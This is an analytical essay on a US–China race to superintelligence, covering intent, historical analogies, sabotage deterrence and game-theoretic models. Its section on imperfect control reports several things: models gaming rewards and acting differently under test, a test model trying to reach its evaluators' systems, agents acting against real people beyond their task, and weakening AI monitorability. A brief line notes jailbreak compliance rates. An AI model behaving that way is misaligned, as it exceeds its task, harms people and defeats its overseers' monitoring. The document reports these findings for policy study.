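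Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction" makes the best-known case against the claim that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. He concludes that this account "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already acting on that belief.

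The claim that China is racing may well have come from Americans, but that does not make it false. It could also become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the claim becomes widely believed.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traced the winner-takes-all view of AI to Washington, where officials moved from worrying about the misuse of AI in general to worrying about China in particular, and then imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. He wrote that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian and had "little or no links to China's military". The military's use of DeepSeek models doesn't necessarily contradict him, because an army can download an open model without its developer's help. For the same reason, the fact that the companies are civilian is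 not very reassuring.

Public evidence suggests that Beijing wants to lead in using AI and to stop depending on the United States, but that it probably has not committed to reaching superintelligence first. The premise that China will compete does not depend on such a commitment. If Chinese companies keep building the best models they can for commercial reasons, China will stay near the frontier whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence.

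### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

Chinese commentators have mostly treated American calls for a slowdown as self-interested. In June, three days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic proposed that leading developers slow down or pause together, with verification. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argued that the company's warnings also advertised its technical strength to investors, and that a pause would protect it from new competitors. It also objected that developers can train models covertly in private data centres, so a company could claim to have slowed down while carrying on as before.

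The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took a harder line in a September article, which Russia's state-owned Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The telecoms expert Ma Jihua told the newspaper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". His suspicion had some basis, since Amodei's September proposal also called for tighter chip controls on China and action against distillation. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to the debate by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

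Beijing Review, a state magazine, published a more conciliatory piece by Edemilson Paraná, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). He described a security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Washington then responds to Chinese advances with more restrictions. He welcomed the agreement Presidents Xi and Trump reached that month to use talks on AI and to prevent its misuse.

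State media publish what the government is happy for people to read, so these articles are better evidence of the official line than of private opinion. None of them contains an offer by China to slow down if the United States does. They do show distrust on both sides, since Ma's complaint about American companies closely resembles what American politicians say about China.

### Safety in Chinese laboratories

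Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 leading developers had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

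More recent models have not closed this gap. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than American frontier models did. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out simulated cyberattacks. Users can also remove the safeguards from any model they can download.

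These results mainly concern misuse and are much weaker evidence about loss of control. Weak safeguards also do not prove that a developer is racing, since a company may neglect safety because it is short of money or because nobody requires it to do more. There are some signs that concern about safety is growing in China. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers now worry about the risks, and Triolo attended a meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China presented a new network of AI safety organisations. Still, anyone who fears careless development has reason to worry about a Chinese lead, even if Beijing's intentions are peaceful.

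### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have misjudged a rival's effort before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942, just as the United States was beginning the Manhattan Project, the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

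In November 1944, American investigators found the first good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, in papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project was far advanced by then, and it continued despite the news. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. The United States used the bomb against Japan three months after Germany had surrendered.

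The missile gap was a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, which was in fact ahead all along. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 of these missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. As late as June 1961, the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. By September, analysts had better satellite photographs and cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

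The analysts had seen very few missiles, so they based their forecast of what the Soviet Union would build on what its factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the error worse by boasting about missiles he did not have. Rendall and colleagues say such errors also recur because groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerate the foreign threat. In AI, much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

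Intelligence agencies have also underestimated how close a rival was. In 1948 American analysts thought the most likely date for a first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Today's estimates of Chinese capability rest on much better evidence than the missile forecasts did. CAISI and its British counterpart were able to test Kimi K3 directly, and published their results a week after its release. Analysts still know little more about secret projects and intentions than their predecessors did. Estimates based on production can also understate a rival's capability. Someone who knew only that Huawei makes 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia would not have predicted a gap of a few months.

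### Planning when intent is uncertain

Military planners often prepare for what a rival can do rather than what it intends, because intentions can change faster than anyone can respond. This is a sound reason to act on Chinese capability now. New chip factories and data centres take years to build, so a country that waited for proof that China was racing might start too late.

China's AI capabilities alone justify some preparations, whatever Beijing intends. The Center for a New American Security proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. Since anyone can download many of these models, such an assessment would help against criminals as well as the Chinese military. Repairing vulnerable software and protecting American models from theft would also help against both. None of these steps threatens China much or requires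 the United States to develop AI faster.

An American sprint to superintelligence might make China more likely to race. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing, and that it has a 40 per cent chance of getting ahead if it races and no chance otherwise. The risk that China gets ahead is then 12 per cent. If a sprint halved a racing China's chance of getting ahead to 20 per cent but raised the chance that it races to 60 per cent, the risk would still be 12 per cent, and the United States would have taken on the dangers of a race without reducing it. If the sprint raised the chance of Chinese racing only to 40 per cent, the risk would fall to 8 per cent. The decision therefore depends on how strongly Beijing would react, which worst-case planners leave out when they assume that China is already racing as fast as it can.

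They also tend to consider only one worst case. A planner who guards against a Chinese victory by treating it as certain unless America races, but ignores loss of control as too speculative, is being reckless about the second danger.

The German case also suggests deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Signs of a Chinese sprint might include the state gathering scarce chips into a single project, top researchers no longer publishing, or the government imposing the kind of secrecy that Rendall and colleagues looked for and did not find. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation; companies, for example, also keep good models secret to make money. Several signs together would justify a much larger American effort. If none appeared for years, planners should lower their estimate of the threat rather than conclude that China was hiding the signs well.

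## The dangers that racing creates

The last premise of the argument for competing is that racing is less dangerous than losing. Racing endangers the leader as well as the follower. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues name three dangers. The United States might race and still lose, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of the AI it built. Governments faced the first two dangers in earlier arms races, but the third is new because a missile has no aims of its own.

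The leading country would also be harmed by less serious accidents. RAND (2026), an American research institute, points out that the value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that got ahead by deploying unreliable systems everywhere might gain little.

### Evidence that control is imperfect

Developers cannot write aims directly into a model. They train it partly by rewarding measurable results, which are only a proxy for what they want. Capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A model with the wrong aims may also behave just as well in training as one with the right aims. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

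AISI reports that it has seen such behaviour in its own work. Its staff once accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

A more serious incident followed in the summer of 2026. AISI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and had given them internet access so they had the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that this was one of several such incidents across the sector. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they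 ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

Developers often guard against such behaviour by having one AI model watch another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can stop the agent before it does harm. On 2 December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The study behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of these properties were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

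These findings show that developers cannot yet guarantee how their models will behave. They are far from showing that a superintelligence would escape human control, and experts disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI might not be superintelligent and might fail to gain any power.

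### How competition could make control worse

All of this would be worrying even if the world had only one AI developer. The case against racing also depends on the claim that rivalry makes loss of control more likely, for which there is less evidence.

Safety work takes time, and a race shortens the time between generations of models. AISI needed until the end of September to repair its testing systems after an incident it had reported in August. A developer whose rival was four months behind would hesitate to stop for that long. A race also moves researchers and compute from safety to capability. It encourages secrecy too, so outside experts cannot check a company's work, and researchers in rival countries cannot easily help one another with a problem they share.

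The danger also grows with the number of racers. Even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

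Officials may also accept more danger when the alternative is defeat. During the Cold War, some people said they would rather be dead than Red. Hendrycks and colleagues think similar reasoning could lead governments to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind intolerable. If several countries took that risk, the combined danger would be larger.

There is some evidence that safety is failing to keep up. AISI observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. But this does not explain why developers are moving so fast. American companies compete with one another for customers and investors, and they would probably hurry even if China had no AI industry.

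*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that comes closer to isolating the effect of rivalry. Participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This evidence is modest, because people in an exercise have less to lose than real officials, but it suggests that belief in a race can produce haste before anyone has established that the race is real.

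There is now direct evidence of the danger of imperfect control. The claim that international competition affects this danger is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

### Why a rival might strike first

A state that expects to be overtaken for good has a reason to fight while it still can, which political scientists call preventive war. If it expected to fall only somewhat behind, it could wait and try to catch up. The leader can promise not to abuse its advantage, but nobody can enforce that promise once the advantage is decisive.

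Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS considers one way around this problem. The United States could give its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have them block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

AI also makes the balance of power hard to judge, because governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles by satellite. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore each believe they had a good chance of winning a war. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. Automation could leave them less time to discover the mistake. A state that was losing ground might find it attractive, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions.

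Taiwan makes the problem worse, because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. American developers depend on those factories, whereas export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese developers. The United States would probably lose more compute than China if a blockade or attack stopped production. If Beijing feared permanent defeat in AI, it might be more willing to let a crisis over Taiwan turn into a war.

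There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack the United States over AI alone. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put that risk at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

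*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, sets out the variables that increase or reduce the pressure to launch a preventive attack. A later RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, takes the work further. The newsletter Import AI concluded from that study that a race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Persuading governments to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make leaders more willing to attack, though it could also make them more careful.

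RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* describes how uncertainty about what AGI will do could push leaders either way. It might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage them from taking a great risk against a danger they cannot gauge. RAND's work therefore identifies the conditions for an attack but does not estimate how likely one is.

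### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped to use this fear. In their 2025 paper, they described an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

1. Each power uses its intelligence services to watch the other's AI projects.
2. If one power seems to be heading for sole possession of superintelligence, the other treats the project as a threat to its survival.
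3. The threatened power sabotages the project covertly, for example by interfering with the training of a model.
4. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centres.
5. Since both powers expect this, neither makes a bid for dominance, and both develop AI more slowly.

The threat would thus serve part of the purpose of a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, unlike in a race, both sides would slow down, even though each is still trying to slow the other.

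Delaney put rough probabilities on the argument. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that Chinese attacks cause this delay and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate how a threat credible enough to stop a race can also lead to war.

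Critics object that the arrangement has no clear red line. Unlike an unmistakable nuclear strike, AI research speeds up gradually, so the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility still restrains it. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show Washington what China would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate.

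Hidden progress is a harder problem. A country could train its models in hardened underground sites or spread the work over many locations. It might also make a sudden advance in its algorithms that foreign spies notice too late. Sabotage might also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI projects will become so resistant to hacking that only missiles can stop them, which would be dangerously unstable.

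MAIM conflicts with protecting a lead, because strong security that prevents a rival from stealing models also takes away the rival's milder ways of interfering. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, and should want companies to put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. People who would rather the United States race should want it to harden its data centres and commit to severe retaliation.

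Even a limited attack could escalate. AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim might see a strike on a data centre as the start of a larger attack. Fear of this might stop China from attacking, in which case its threat to attack would not deter the United States. China might also hold back because it expected to catch up by copying American methods.

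In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that the temptation to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the best course is to make that situation more stable. Their point about the temptation is fair, but it does not show that threats are the best way to handle it, and two other proposals avoid relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on surviving the arrival of AGI without disaster, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The United States would do this by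 making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) combines the fears of war and of loss of control in one argument. They take two assumptions from advocates of racing and ask what else follows from them, without trying to predict how powerful AI will become. One assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to have it. The other is that states are rational, care above all about their own survival and understand what superintelligence would mean.

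On these assumptions, any state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would regard the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no reason to fear that China would race to build it. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres, energy use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Finally, China might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety.

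Theft presents a similar difficulty. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

The assumptions also make loss of control more dangerous, because the AI involved could defeat the armed forces of a great power. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to outclass every other AI system at the time. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably require an extremely fast jump in capability, and methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it. They also warn that whoever controlled such a system could endanger American democracy. They conclude that the two countries should both prefer restraint to racing, as long as each can be confident that the other is holding back.

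A defender of racing can avoid the trap by rejecting one of the assumptions, but each option has drawbacks. Denying that the winner would gain a decisive advantage removes much of the motive for a preventive attack, but also the best reason for racing at almost any risk. The danger of losing control remains. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also worked, observes in a post on the theses behind racing (Mateusz) that an AI system could badly destabilise civilisation without being able to give either country a reliable victory. A race without a winner could also leave both sides in a standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons.

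A defender could instead argue that China doesn't understand the stakes. This fits the evidence that Beijing has not committed to reaching superintelligence first, and it would make a Chinese attack less likely. But if China isn't hurrying, the United States has less need to hurry either.

The most promising reply is to accept both assumptions but deny that a frightened state would attack. The Soviet Union responded to America's nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. A defender can argue that China would likewise respond to an American lead by spying, copying and building faster. This is a reasonable reading of history, although the Soviet Union never faced a rival that was about to make its nuclear weapons useless. The reply also addresses only the part of the argument about war.

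The trap therefore applies to people who, like Aschenbrenner, want to race because they expect superintelligence to be decisive. It applies much less to someone who wants America to lead in AI for the same reasons as in any other important technology. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

### If the rival races anyway

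Advocates of racing reply that anybody's race to superintelligence, including China's, creates all these dangers. If China will race whatever the United States does, they argue, American restraint removes only the American share of the risk. A Chinese system that escaped human control would threaten Americans as much as an American one would.

Restraint could even increase the danger if the most careful developers are the ones who hold back. Rendall and colleagues accept that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Chinese developers publish little about safety, which gives the argument some support. Anyone who believes that American companies are more careful has good reason to want them to stay in the race.

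Restraint would not necessarily prevent a war. If the United States held back and China approached a decisive advantage, the United States would be the one with a reason to strike first.

Katzke and Futerman describe how a state might race even though it understands the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. It goes ahead because that seems the smaller risk.

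The example works only if an American superintelligence prevents a Chinese one. Suppose it only halved the chance of a Chinese one, from 20 to 10 per cent, and the two dangers were independent. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, hardly lower than the 20 per cent from holding back.

Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is meant to reduce the American part of this risk by giving the United States time for safety work, after which it would use its stronger position to negotiate safety rules for everyone. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. It would also have to choose to use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration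 cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the aims people intended.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put more effort into AI safety research, both alone and with China, and to share what it learns. They do not ask it to stop developing AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning applies to AI, even if the rival is racing, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing safety methods would not slow a determined Chinese programme, but it could make that programme less dangerous while letting the United States keep its lead, provided the methods did not also help China build more capable models.

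## When racing is the rational choice

Two countries can both race even though both see that the race endangers them, because each does better by racing than by stopping. To study when this happens, game theorists treat each country as a single player that ranks outcomes by its own interests and chooses the best response to what it expects the other to do. A country should race regardless of what its rival does only if racing is the better choice both when the rival races and when it holds back.

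### Two games that call for different policies

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the term. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at RAND in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). The police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the AI version, each country ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both pausing, both racing, and pausing alone.

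The trust game, also called the stag hunt, swaps the order of the top two outcomes. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, yet a hunter who expects his partner to go after rabbits should do the same. In the AI version, each country would rather pause together than race alone, but would still rather race than be the only one to pause. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both stable, meaning neither country can gain by switching alone.

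In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to pause, even if it believes the other will keep it. An agreement therefore needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, or some way to make winning less valuable. In a trust game, neither side wants to cheat on a partner who is complying, so each mainly needs good evidence that the other has paused. Developing at full speed makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma that nobody can change, but in a trust game it can cause the race that both sides wanted to avoid.

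### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equally matched countries each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, for an expected value of 0.5. A country that races alone will finish first, but with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent and each is equally likely to win.

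| A country's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, so C must be below about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.375 − 0.25C > −0.15C, so C must be below 3.75.

Below 2.33, racing is best whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 2.33 to 3.75, they are in a trust game, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 3.75, a country should pause even if its rival races, because racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 25 per cent, and an even chance of winning would not make up for that.

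In the middle range, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to pause. If C is 3, a country gains 0.1 by pausing if its rival also pauses, and loses 0.075 if the rival races. It should therefore pause if it thinks the chance of the rival pausing is above 0.075/0.175, or about 43 per cent. This threshold is lower for a country that fears catastrophe more, falling from 83 per cent if C is 2.5 to 12.5 per cent if C is 3.5.

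Even in the prisoner's dilemma, each country would prefer an agreement that bound both to pause. If C is 1, racing alone is worth 0.70 and pausing together 0.5, so a penalty of more than 0.2 for racing alone would remove the temptation to cheat.

The lower threshold depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. If that danger were 5 per cent instead of 15, a country would be tempted to race against a pausing rival until C reached 9. The danger of a joint race, which critics of racing tend to stress, does not affect this temptation.

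### Arguments about which game it is

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how an argument against racing can turn one game into the other. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They intend only the order of these numbers to matter.

They first cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its catastrophic risks. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country then has nothing to gain by racing against a rival that holds back. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces a trust game.

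The last step assumes that cooperation would work well, which is much of what advocates of racing dispute. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have strengthened their case by raising their score for holding back alone above 0, since losing should be less bad if the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Under their final numbers, racing is still the better response to a rival that races. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

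Katzke and Futerman also call the contest a trust dilemma. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a rule for when a race is one. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, either that side wins or everyone is doomed. Building alone is worse than not building if the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

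In the post, neither side benefits from a pause, whereas in the worked example each has an even chance of a safe win later. If a mutual pause were worth 0 in the worked example too, a country would be tempted to race against a pausing rival until C reached 5.67, rather than 2.33. Governments should therefore find a temporary pause easier to accept than a permanent ban, as long as they expect to share in the benefits of AI afterwards.

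### When a second racer adds no danger

Abraham and colleagues at RAND modelled two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of developing AGI, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

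Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust game. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c rises above 2.4.

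In this model, accelerating is always the best response to a rival that accelerates, however large c becomes. Both countries bear the harm c as soon as one of them accelerates, and it does not grow when the other joins in. The second country therefore faces the same danger whether or not it accelerates, but accelerating gives it a chance to win. The same is true in the worked example if the chance of catastrophe stays at 15 per cent when both race. Against a rival that races, racing is then worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth −0.15C. Racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of C, so the upper threshold disappears.

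Much therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It could do so by pushing the first to go faster or by building a dangerous system of its own. But it could reduce the danger by being more careful than its rival and finishing first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the strongest formal case for racing. It too assumes a catastrophe that would hit everyone and a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. Under these assumptions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys its AI or waits. There is also a "suicide region", in which players rush to deploy even though they expect the outcome to be bad on balance, and a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. This is a good reason to doubt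 that fear alone will stop a race, but a weaker reason to recommend racing, because the players end up with an outcome they would all prefer to avoid.

The RAND researchers also have the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI has a chance p of not arriving, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. Suppose that accelerating would bring a net gain of 1 if AGI arrived in that round. To keep both countries careful, developing carefully together must then bring each of them (1 − p)/p more per round than accelerating alone would. That is 0.11 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 1 if the chance is 50 per cent. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would thus find restraint harder to maintain as AGI came to seem closer.

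A country that can see what happened in earlier rounds can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is likely to be far off and mutual caution leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual haste. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the contest as a series of games and finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

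Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same payoffs, the same information and the same view of the risks. They also leave out the possibility that a country could benefit from coming second and copying the leader. Chinese developers have done fairly well by copying, so this omission may make racing look more attractive than it is, at least for China.

### What rivals know about each other

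*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level that team chose. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety.

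Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, its maximum, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to a C of 0 in the worked example. An e of 0.3 corresponds to a C of about 2.33. Hating a rival more therefore has the same effect on the choice as fearing catastrophe less.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, the highest enmity and μ equal to 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33 per cent chance if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent chance if each knows both. A team that doesn't know how capable it is would run a risk for an uncertain gain, whereas a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone knows that the top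 two teams are close in capability, the leader has to cut safety until the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

If enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, the teams are sometimes safer when everyone's capability is public than when each knows only its own. Reducing enmity always helps. Halving it in the same example lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent when everyone's capability is public. Adding teams generally makes matters worse, and with five teams at the highest enmity the chance rises to 67 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that, above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

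The result about information may not count against publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, neither firm can count on a timely response to its own stop, and racing until disaster can be stable. It cannot be stable if both firms see everything immediately and know each other to be rational.

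The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. With a middling level of trust, they could stop at once or race to disaster. As trust becomes high, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls towards zero. Knowing who is ahead can encourage firms to take risks, while knowing whether a rival has stopped can make it safe to stop too. Governments may want less information of the first kind and more of the second, but the same inspections may reveal both.

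### A leader and a laggard

The United States and China are not equally matched, although both the worked example and the RAND model assume they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability and varies the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In its model, a country that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a country that pauses has none.

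They find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust either of those outcomes is stable. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader has a good chance of winning even with full precautions, while the laggard is likely to lose unless it cuts corners.

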